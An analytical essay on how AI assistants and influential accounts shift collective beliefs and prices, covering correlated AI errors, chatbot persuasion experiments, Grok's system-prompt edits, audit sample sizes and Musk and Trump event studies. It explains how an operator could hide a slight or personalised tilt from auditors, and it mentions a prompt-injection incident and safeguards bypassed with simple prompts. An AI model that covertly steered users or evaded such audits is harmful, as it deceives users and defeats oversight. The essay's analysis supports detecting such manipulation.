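Competition lets users switch from an assistant that serves them badly, and a second assistant can reveal a mistake in the first. How often it does depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on one yes-or-no question in ten. The second will contradict the first in 90% of the cases where the first is wrong if their errors are independent, but in only 55% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in the nine-model study.

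Competing assistants are probably more useful against deliberate steering than against honest error, because a competitor has little reason to favour the same security or advertiser. Users still have to ask both assistants and work out which one to believe. If a takeover lasted only a few hours, most users would not have time to notice a problem, let alone switch.

### What people consulted before

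An assistant that causes a shared error can still make a group more accurate if it replaces a worse rumour that everyone had heard. Suppose 1,000 people give one-third of the weight to a single rumour that is typically 20 points off, and the rest to their own independent estimates. Their average is then typically about 6.7 points off. If they listen instead to an assistant that is typically 10 points off, their average is typically about 3.3 points off. But if ten unrelated rumours had each reached a tenth of the people, the rumours' errors would have partly cancelled, and the average would have been about 2.1 points off. Replacing those rumours with the assistant would make the group less accurate, even though the assistant is typically more accurate than each rumour.

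Early evidence from investors' online discussions is mixed. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared Seeking Alpha, a site for investment analysis, with WallStreetBets, a forum known for speculative trading. On Seeking Alpha, AI-assisted posts tended to be analytical, and their optimism or pessimism predicted later returns. Trading by ordinary investors was also more informative where people used AI more. On WallStreetBets, AI-assisted posts were associated with emotional language and preceded higher volatility. AI may not have caused this, since its use there rose after surges in buying. People seem to use AI for what they already came to each site to do.

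*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites two other studies in which generative AI made ordinary investors' trading more informative. Svensson's reply to Morris and Shin also favours a good public source over poor private research. Neither paper shows that the people who benefit will make different mistakes from one another.

### Existing law and the cost of special rules

Those who oppose new rules point out that fraud and market manipulation are already illegal. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone, licensed or not, from deceiving people in connection with buying or selling a security. An operator that lied about a share to profit from its own holdings could break this rule, and so could an intruder who did the same through a hijacked assistant.

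In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) rejects the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He says firms remain responsible for what their tools do and for telling investors how they use them, but concedes that errors "could propagate at an alarming speed" if an industry widely adopts the same tools. In the speech *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, SEC Commissioner Peirce (2025) asked the agency to identify a particular AI problem before writing any rule, and said its earlier proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive data analytics was clumsy.

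Special rules for chatbots could also restrict speech. On the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane described chatbots as a way of passing knowledge between people. He said requiring official approval before release would be "catnip for censorship", because officials would start by testing models on politically sensitive questions. This is a serious objection to approving models in advance, but a much weaker one to making operators disclose their financial interests, because disclosure doesn't restrict the assistant's opinions.

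Existing law also leaves gaps. Rule 10b-5 requires proof that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless, so it does not cover an honest error, however many people share it. The rule covers securities, so it often would not apply to an operator that skewed answers about an election or a recession. Even deliberate steering could be hard to prove when the assistant gives its answers in private. Goldstein adds that regulators usually look for communication or intent before they act against collusion, and the simulated AI speculators coordinated without either.

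Peirce also favours a narrower reading of a broad anti-fraud provision in the law on investment advisers, according to GRIP, a compliance news service. That provision also gives the SEC power to write rules, so a narrower reading need not legalise any fraud. But it would leave the agency less able to respond if the courts found a gap in the law.

### What evidence would support the view

Prices should move as an assistant's users act on what it tells them. They should then stay at their new level if it mainly spreads good information, and later reverse if it mainly spreads mistakes. A quick reversal would show that traders correct errors, but also that the assistant had been causing them. If prices didn't reverse within a few weeks, that would prove little, since the Manifold bets contained no information and still had a detectable effect on prices after 60 days. Researchers would have to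 follow prices until something independent of the assistant showed whether it had been right, such as a company's profits or the outcome of the event in a prediction market.

The other evidence would come from users, whose decisions should improve without becoming more alike. In the earlier example of 1,000 forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.1, their average was typically 3.2 points off. Suppose an assistant cuts each person's typical error from 10 points to 8. If the correlation stays at 0.1, the average is typically 2.5 points off, and the optimists are right. If the correlation rises to 0.2, the average is typically 3.6 points off, which is worse than before. The average becomes less accurate once the correlation exceeds about 0.16, so measuring only whether individual users had improved would not show whether the group's average had improved.

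## The view that the danger lies in who controls the assistant

An honest assistant that is typically 10 percentage points off will guess too high on some questions and too low on others. Over 100 unrelated questions, its errors would average out to about 1 point. But if its operator tilts every answer 3 points in one direction, the tilt stays at 3 points no matter how many questions people ask. People who worry mainly about control therefore think that a small deliberate tilt can do more harm than a much larger honest error.

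In markets, the operator can also choose the timing. It can buy a share before having the assistant recommend it more often, then keep up the recommendations while arbitrageurs who bet against the share lose money and clients, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Unlike an operator that finds an honest mistake and usually wants to fix it, an operator that planted the error wants to hide it.

An operator could tilt an assistant's recommendations too slightly for any user to notice, because each user sees only one answer and that answer is reasonable. Suppose a million users ask which of two similar funds to buy, and the assistant normally recommends each fund half the time. If the operator raises one fund's share to 52%, another 20,000 users get that recommendation. If one in ten of them follows it and invests $5,000, the fund takes in an extra $10 million.

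How much this danger matters depends on how often operators would use an assistant to steer people's beliefs. Every assistant makes unintentional errors, but steering requires an operator that wants to do it, can change what people believe and expects to get away with it.

### The largest change an operator could cause

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how far a firm can steer people. Take every change that the firm could make to its algorithm, work out how much each one would alter people on average, and pick the largest result. In symbols,

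performative power = the largest value, over all possible changes f, of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here N is the number of people, z(u) describes person u as things stand, z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm makes change f, and dist is the distance between the two. The formula uses the expected value, E, because people's reactions are partly random. For an assistant, z(u) could be a user's estimate of the chance of a recession. If the most effective change would move the estimates of one-third of users by 6 percentage points and leave the rest unchanged, the operator's performative power is 2 percentage points.

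Performative power measures what a firm could do, whether or not the firm does it, so an experiment that tests a single change gives a minimum figure. The measure also ignores direction. If an operator moves half its users up by 5 points and the other half down by 5, its performative power is at least 5 points, but the average belief stays the same. Performative power is therefore an upper limit on how far the operator can shift the average.

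*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey of the field, distinguishes two ways for a firm to predict people well. It can learn what they will do, or steer them towards what it has predicted. Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a firm can gain from steering, beyond what it gains from learning, is proportional to its performative power. An assistant's good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that its operator is honest. If enough users buy a share because the assistant forecasts a rise, their buying may make the forecast come true.

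To study what raises or lowers this power, Hardt and colleagues use a model in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Suppose three people make videos lasting 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and each would add up to 10 minutes to get a platform's recommendation. If the platform recommends only videos of at least 30 minutes, the second person adds 10 minutes, the third already qualifies and the first gives up. The average change is 3.3 minutes, and no other single cut-off produces a larger one. If the platform can personalise the cut-off, it can set 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and all three add 10.

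Good alternatives reduce the platform's power, because people who could do nearly as well elsewhere will put up with less. When two firms in the model offer identical services and everyone picks the better deal, a firm that demands more than necessary loses everyone to its rival, so in equilibrium neither firm has any performative power. But if all the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly.

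This result only partly applies to assistants, because users cannot see that an assistant recommends one fund 52% of the time, whereas video makers can see what each platform demands of them. Competition probably limits an operator's power to charge high prices or give obviously bad answers much more than its power to bias its answers in ways users can't see.

### What an operator might want

An operator could gain from an assistant that favours its investments and advertisers, praises its shares, or helps politicians who would tax and regulate it lightly. The person in charge may have separate interests. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk has backed Republican candidates with more than $445 million. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, long gave to Democrats, later supported more Republicans, and is not funding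 anyone in the 2026 election.

Musk has both posted from an influential personal account and run a company that operates an AI assistant. In the Bitcoin episode of 2021, he posted from his own account, so traders could take into account that the words were his. His company xAI makes Grok, which answers questions about Tesla, Bitcoin and politicians in the same neutral tone it uses for questions about cooking. Someone who discounts Musk's posts might not discount Grok's answers. However, the episodes described below concern politics, and none of them shows that Grok's answers were slanted to move a share price.

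### Whether a chatbot can change people's minds

The closest evidence on an operator's power comes from experiments in which researchers told chatbots to argue for a political position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these, with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The study covered 707 issues.

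Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the AI's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. About 30% of such a chatbot's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

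The results also suggest that an operator's power comes from how it adjusts a model after initial training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had adjusted them differently at this stage. That is slightly more than the gain the researchers predict from a hundred times as much computing power. Outsiders cannot see this stage of training, so an operator could make its assistant more persuasive without anyone else knowing how or why.

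Tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.43 points on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that personalisation raises performative power, because the experiment tested a narrower kind of personalisation. The chatbot had the same goal for everyone in a given condition and changed only its arguments, while the platform in the theory can have a different goal for each person. Personalisation may help an operator more by letting it choose whom to influence than by tailoring the arguments.

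*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*, puts the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. For comparison, it gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how much political advertising shifts vote choices.

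In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, people were about 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if the AI had argued for that candidate instead of the opponent. In Canada, telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence greatly weakened its case for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre.

Participants' beliefs about the AI matter here because a steered assistant would appear neutral. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. A Nature Asia press summary (2025) instead describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

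Newer models still have this ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, run in August and November 2025 with 19,145 Prolific participants and seven models. In the first, AI conversations raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. These figures look larger than Hackenburg's partly because they count how many people ended up in favour, and a small change of opinion can be enough to add someone to that group. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and none of the chatbots ever refused the task.

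An assistant can also influence people without arguing with them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest one side. These people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. This is closer to ordinary use than a debate is, because the participants were trying to write something.

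Part of the effect of a persuasive conversation seems to last. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues compared each person's immediate change with their later one and estimated that slightly more than a third of the effect lasted over a month. When they compared the people assigned to the two AIs, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, but this was too small to distinguish from chance with the number of people who returned. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

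These effects probably look larger because paid participants differ from ordinary users. The participants had agreed to discuss politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose long, demanding political conversations in their own time. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. But Hackenburg's participants averaged seven turns, even though they could have stopped after two and still been paid. Ordinary users may also return to the same assistant for years.

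*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information. As a rough calculation, if an operator moved all of these users by 3 points, the average preference of all adults would shift by 0.24 to 1.2 points, depending on the share of adults who use AI this way. If one-third of that shift lasted a month, 0.08 to 0.4 points would remain. That could decide a very close election, but it is far below the 9.4 points measured in the laboratory. None of these experiments asked people to forecast a price or invest money.

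### What happened to Grok

Operators can change an assistant's answers overnight by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions they add to every conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's system prompt. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Users of the social network X noticed within hours. SpaceDaily reported that when one of them asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

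The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said someone had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its checks and monitor Grok around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The inserted topic matched Musk's public statements about South Africa, but that does not establish who ordered the edit. If xAI's explanation is correct, the episode was closer to an insider taking over the assistant than to the operator steering it.

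Musk acted more openly that summer. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok shifting to the right and that it had new instructions to assume that some information from the media was biased.

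Grok then began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the prompt on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told reporters that models like Grok do not precisely understand their system prompts. An operator that changes a few words may therefore change the model's output far more than it intended.

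According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper later measured the changes by recreating several versions of Grok with xAI's old system prompts and asking them 41 political questions from a research institute's survey. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* notes that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

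A subtler case also came to light in July 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok 4, then the newest version, looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Other developers confirmed it, and xAI appears to have stopped it with an unannounced change to the prompt, according to AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*. The behaviour might have come from hidden instructions, which would have been deliberate, or from training, which could have produced it by accident. In either case, Musk's opinions could influence answers that users took to be the assistant's own.

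A political slant in an assistant's answers does not prove that anyone intended it. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of almost 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. In a test of 30 races without web search, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok refused to choose in 27. According to Begeek, Parikh concluded that GPT's slant came from its training and Grok's mainly from what it searched for and which sources it used. The researchers also found about 1,240 tokens (words or fragments of words) of hidden text, possibly instructions, in a request to Grok.

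Outsiders can also make an assistant misbehave. In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes this to prompt injection, meaning planted text that overrides a chatbot's instructions. Musk heads the company that operates Grok, so the company is unlikely to have steered it to do this deliberately.

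### How many answers an audit needs

Most of these changes were easy to spot because Grok said outrageous things or gave itself away. A careful operator would make a smaller change. To find one, an auditor could ask the assistant many questions before and after a suspected change and count how often its answers favour one side. If that share rises from p₁ to p₂, then

answers needed in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

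The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a shift from 50% to 52%, the bracket equals 0.4996 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the auditor needs about 9,800 independent answers before the change and another 9,800 after it. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number:

| Share of answers favouring one side | Answers needed before and again after |
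|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 380 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 |

A computer program can collect 9,800 answers fairly quickly, so an auditor who knows where to look can detect a small tilt. If the auditor has to watch 100 topics, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms per check. To keep the chance of even one false alarm to about 5%, the auditor would need about 23,300 answers per topic both before and after the change, or about 2.3 million in each period.

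The auditor also needs "before" answers, so it must start collecting them before there is any reason for suspicion. The *Times* could test old versions of Grok because xAI's past prompts were available. That method would miss a tilt the operator had added through training, unless the old model was still available too. And the answers must come from the product people use. Convovo tested the models through the interface for software developers, but the consumer apps refused the same request. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users experience, although Parikh got similar recommendations from the apps after bypassing their safeguards with simple prompts.

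### Why personalised answers defeat the test

Suppose an operator tilts an assistant's answers by 20 percentage points, but only for the one user in ten who has mentioned having a brokerage account. The average shift over all users is 2 points. An auditor who opens new accounts with no history will see no shift, even after 10 million answers. If the auditor knew which users the operator had targeted, 90 answers from them before the change and 90 after it would be enough to detect the shift.

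Recruiting real users helps, but each user's answers are correlated. If 100 users give 98 answers each, and any two answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 9,800 answers provide only about as much information as 920 independent ones. The auditor could question the same people before and after the change, but they will have had other conversations in between, and the assistant may have adapted to those conversations.

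The Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The users asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the assistant's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, rated them for partisan slant. In preliminary results, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

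An ordinary audit could miss even this, because if half the users are Democrats and half are Republicans, the two slants cancel out and the average answer looks neutral. The opposite slants would do little to the collective belief, though they might push the two groups further apart. The Princeton design finds such differences because it compares the answers each user gets with and without memory. But it would miss a slant the operator applied in both settings, because that slant would not show up as a difference between them.

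### What holds operators back

People who think this danger is exaggerated can point out that users quickly noticed Musk's changes, the press covered them and xAI reversed several. Exposure can also weaken an assistant's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people given a strong warning that a chatbot was politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than others did. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10, so an exposed operator might lose influence without its industry losing much.

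The Grok record also suggests that operators have imprecise control over what they change, since many answers moved in the direction Musk did not want. An operator that wanted a 2-point tilt might cause a scandal. That risk is a good argument against crude edits to a prompt, but it applies less to an operator that tests a change on thousands of conversations before releasing it. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasiveness of the open models they tested by 2.3 points.

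Employees are another restraint. Training a bias into a model may take several engineers, who leave records and could talk to journalists or regulators. Editing a system prompt may take only one person, and xAI said someone had bypassed its review in the May 2025 incident. Review by colleagues works better against a rogue employee than against an owner who can dismiss the reviewers. Musk, for example, announced the "fix" publicly and it went ahead.

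Rivals have the skills and computing power to run large audits, and they would gain customers by exposing a competitor. Their assistants may also lean the other way, as Grok and GPT did in Convovo's test. But rivals have less reason to expose a tilt that benefits them too. They might all want the public to be optimistic about AI companies' shares, or sceptical of strict AI regulation, and each could tilt its answers that way without any agreement.

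## How far one social-media account moves prices

Social-media posts are the best-measured cases of one source influencing many traders. Most of the research uses event studies, which compare an asset's return after an event with the return expected had the event not happened.

### How an event study works

The researcher starts with an estimation window, a period before the event that shows how the asset usually behaves. Cunha, Lobão and Alves (2025), in *Social Media, Market Regulation and CEO Influence*, studied Elon Musk's tweets about Tesla and used the 90 trading days before each one. Those days show how strongly the share tends to follow the market, a number called beta. One of their two models then gives the return to expect on the day of the tweet:

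expected return = risk-free return + beta × (market return − risk-free return)

The risk-free return is what a short-term government bill pays, which is close to zero over a single day. Whatever the formula fails to explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose the market rises 1% on the day of a post, and a share with a beta of 1.5 rises 5.5%. The expected return is about 1.5%, so the abnormal return is about 4%.

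The last step is a significance test, because a 4% abnormal return means little if the share often moves that much unexpectedly. The test divides the abnormal return by the standard deviation of the abnormal returns in the estimation window. If the standard deviation is 2%, the ratio is 2, and chance alone would produce an abnormal return at least that large on about one ordinary day in twenty. Many researchers use one in twenty as the cutoff for significance, though Cunha and colleagues also count results that chance would produce one time in ten.

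To measure an effect over several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns. Random movements add up too, roughly in proportion to the square root of the time, so a longer window needs a much bigger effect. For a share whose abnormal return is typically 3% a day, a single event has to produce at least this much to pass the one-in-twenty test:

| Length of window | Smallest significant abnormal return |
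|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.3% |
| 30 minutes | 1.6% |
| 1 day | 5.9% |
| 5 days | 13% |
| 60 trading days | 46% |

These figures hold if returns are independent over time and equally volatile throughout a 390-minute trading day. A post that raises the price by 2% would stand out in minute-by-minute data but be hard to detect in daily data, unless the researcher could average over many such posts. A short window also makes it more plausible that nothing else moved the price, but it can miss a slow reaction.

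### Musk and cryptocurrency

Ante's first study covered six occasions on which Musk mentioned a cryptocurrency on Twitter. It measured abnormal returns, the difference between an asset's actual return and its past average. After Musk added "#bitcoin" to his profile, Bitcoin's abnormal return reached 6.31% in 30 minutes and later peaked at 18.99%. The peak came after four hours according to Ante's summary, but after seven according to Blockchain Research Lab (2021), the institute Ante co-founded. After Musk tweeted "One word: Doge", Dogecoin's abnormal return reached about 8% in five minutes and 17.31% in an hour.

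Trading volume was abnormally high after all six events, but returns were significant after only four. According to the institute's summary, four of the six may have been reactions to earlier market events and had little or no significant effect on prices. That leaves two posts as evidence of a large effect.

A larger study by Ante examined 47 tweets. The average abnormal return was 1.46% in the minute of the tweet, 1.50% in the next minute and 0.62% in the minute after that. Later per-minute returns were mostly indistinguishable from noise. Five minutes after posting, the abnormal return was positive for 91% of the tweets. Prices rose gradually for about an hour and then fell somewhat, but some of the average gain remained after two hours, when the chart ended.

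Most of this came from Dogecoin, which gained 2.2% in the minute of a tweet and another 2.2% in the next. The average effect of the 14 Bitcoin tweets was not significant. Blockchain Research Lab's *The “Musk Effect”* explains that good and bad news cancelled out. Cryptocurrency experts had classed four of the Bitcoin tweets as negative and ten as neutral or positive. After those ten, Bitcoin's abnormal return averaged 3.7% over two hours.

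That average depends heavily on two events. The "#bitcoin" profile change came with a 14.3% rise over two hours, and a statement that Tesla had "diamond hands", slang for refusing to sell, came with a 16.9% rise. The other eight events average about 0.7%. The biggest fall, 11.9% in two hours, followed the news that Tesla would stop accepting Bitcoin as payment. Tesla was a large holder of Bitcoin, so traders who responded to its plans were reacting to information as well as to Musk's fame.

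The Dogecoin tweets are harder to explain that way, since Musk said they were jokes. They tended to come after the price had already risen about 2% in six hours, so some of the later gain may have been the same rise continuing. But an existing trend can hardly explain a jump in the same minute as the tweet.

In *Analysis of Bitcoin’s price spike in context of Elon Musk’s Twitter activity*, Zaman, Yaqub and Saleem (2023) found that the number of tweets mentioning Bitcoin rose after Musk changed his profile, and that this rise came before the price increase. The tone of those tweets barely changed. Musk seems to have got people talking about Bitcoin without making them speak any better of it, which fits the idea that traders were buying because they expected others to notice too.

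### Musk and Tesla shares

Musk's tweets had a much less visible effect on the shares of his own company, Tesla. Cunha and colleagues collected 3,158 tweets from 2012 to 2021, including 943 about Tesla posted on 621 different days. To separate the effects of different tweets, they kept only the first tweet of a month, and only if Musk had posted nothing else about Tesla for five days on either side. That left 33 events.

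Over the five trading days that began with the tweet, six of the 33 events had significant abnormal returns, three up and three down. At the 10% significance level, chance alone would produce about three such events, and six or more about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence of any effect. But on the day of the tweet, 15 of the 33 events had significant abnormal returns, 11 of them rises, compared with the three or so expected by chance.

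The researchers still conclude that the tweets had no significant impact, partly because of a further test on all 2,420 trading days. In that test, the probability of an abnormal return was 25% on days without a tweet and about 30% on days with one, a difference small enough to be chance. But they count only 202 abnormal days, or 8% of all days, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% baseline. Their finding that nobody could reliably profit from following the tweets seems sound, but the claim that the tweets had no effect on the price looks too strong.

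Cunha and colleagues warn that so few observations per event could hide a real effect, and the choice of events makes this worse. Their 33 events omit Musk's most famous Tesla tweet, which claimed in August 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take the company private. That tweet raised the share price by about 6% and led to fraud charges from the SEC, the American securities regulator. The researchers found no significant five-day effect after that case and attribute this to the regulator, but only five of their events came later, and one of those had a significant same-day effect under both of their models.

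*The Effect of CEO Public Behaviour on the Company's Valuation*, however, found sudden jumps in both Tesla's price and its volatility after public controversies around Musk between October and December 2023. It used high-frequency prices because the ordinary event study was too coarse. Shareholders had good reason to care whether Musk was driving away customers, so these jumps, too, could be reactions to information.

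Cunha and colleagues offer a plausible reason why Bitcoin and Dogecoin reacted more than Tesla did. A listed company must publish important news through official channels, so investors may already know it by the time the company's chief executive tweets. Nobody had a comparable duty to publish news about Dogecoin.

### Trump's posts on interest rates, companies and tariffs

Donald Trump's posts provide a far larger sample, and their clearest lasting effect is on expected interest rates. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) measured how tweets in which Trump pressed the US Federal Reserve for looser policy affected futures contracts whose prices reflect the rate traders expect the Fed to set. Within about five minutes, each tweet lowered the expected rate by an average of 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Fed usually moves its rate by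 25 basis points at a time, so the average tweet raised the implied chance of a cut by about one percentage point.

As a check, the researchers looked at contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting, and so before it could have acted on any pressure. Those contracts hardly moved. Over a whole day, the average effect on the other contracts grew to 2.15 basis points, equivalent to a change of 8.6 percentage points in the chance of a rate cut. That figure is less certain because other news could also have moved prices during the day.

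They also found signs that the Fed's policy itself became looser in the months after such tweets. A president can put real pressure on a central bank, so traders who lowered their forecasts may have been right. *Threats to central bank independence* (Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues, 2023), the version published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, repeats the main results.

For the stock market as a whole, the average effect is tiny. *Social media, high‐frequency trading, and market making after‐hours* (Scharnowski, 2026) matched 2,392 of Trump's tweets from 2020 with prices recorded every thousandth of a second for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices dipped for no more than about two seconds, and the dip in the first second was roughly $3.50 on a $1 million holding. Volatility peaked within about a second at about 45% above its earlier level,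 then returned to normal after about ten seconds.

Trading volume barely changed, which suggests that dealers' computer programs adjusted quotes in response to the tweet before most people could have read it. Only 14% of the tweets contained economic keywords, so an average over all of them could easily hide the effect of a few important ones.

Tweets that named a company moved its share price more. *Do Investors Care About Presidential Company‐Specific Tweets?* found that these tweets affected prices, trading volume and volatility, most strongly before Trump first took office, with some evidence that the price changes reversed within days. Machus and colleagues, whose work Scharnowski reviews, also found that prices rose after favourable mentions and fell after unfavourable ones, then reversed. In August 2025, shares in the clothing company American Eagle rose 20% after Trump praised one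 of its advertisements, according to Straight Arrow's *The market largely ignores Trump’s posts. These are the exceptions*.

Tariff announcements show why it is hard to separate a speaker's effect on prices from the effect of the news. *Share price reactions to tariff imposition announcements during the first Trump administration* (Wengerek, Uhde and Hippert, 2025) covers 4,624 announcements and 1,194 American companies. Share prices fell both when the Trump administration announced tariffs and when foreign governments announced retaliation. If foreign governments' announcements have the same kind of effect, much of the response to a tariff post must come from the tariff itself.

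On 9 April 2025 Trump posted that it was "a great time to buy" and, hours later, announced a 90-day pause in most of the new tariffs. Stocks closed sharply higher. The announcement would have moved prices if it had come from any official source. The earlier post contained no policy, but its effect is hard to isolate because both came on the same day. Fortune (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that some investors had begun to wait 72 hours before acting on a post by Trump, in case he changed his mind.

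### How traders learn to ignore an account

Trump posted often during the 2026 war with Iran, which gave traders months of posts to learn from. In April, Axios' *Charted* (2026) still called White House posts key drivers of oil and share prices. By July, Axios' *Bond traders are tuning out Trump posts* (2026) reported a JPMorgan analysis that found most of Trump's posts on the Middle East had no dramatic effect on interest-rate volatility over 30 minutes, though a handful did.

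According to Straight Arrow, the bank divided the war into three periods for that analysis and counted how often the yield on two-year US government bonds moved by more than one basis point after a post. In the first month, yields rose after a large share of posts, but that share later dropped. Posts that suggested the conflict was easing continued to lower yields about as often as before. Traders had apparently stopped treating each threat as news, but they still learned something from a step towards peace.

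Oil prices moved more. Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026) tracked 269 posts that mentioned Iran or the Strait of Hormuz between February and August. Oil futures moved by an average of 0.73% in the five minutes after a post, compared with 0.2% in an average five minutes. This probably overstates the posts' effect, because when the market was closed, Axios used the first five minutes after it reopened, which would also reflect everything else that had happened in the meantime.

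Market moves can also prompt posts. According to Scharnowski, *A Modern Take on Market Efficiency* (Abdi, Kormanyos and colleagues, 2021) found that Trump's tweets were reactions to existing market conditions and provided no new information. In The Conversation's *The market moves before Trump posts*, researchers describe 15 bursts of unusual trading around 1,341 posts from early 2026. In several of them, the price moved before the post appeared. Oil, for instance, began to fall sharply about 20 minutes before Trump announced "good and productive" talks with Iran.

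An event study that measures prices from the time of the post would miss that early fall, while one that starts half an hour earlier would count trades people made before the post was public as part of its effect. The researchers say their data cannot prove insider trading. They reran every test with the posts' times shifted by 24 hours to check that the time of day did not explain the pattern.

### False posts

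A false post helps separate the effect of a trusted source from the effect of true news, because no real event justifies a new price. Three American cases are well documented, and in each the price move reversed once someone with authority denied the story.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 lost about 1%, or some $136 billion, in roughly two minutes. It recovered within a few more minutes, as the agency's staff and the White House said the report was false. Traders and programs that trade on headlines got the story directly from the account, and thousands of users passed it on.

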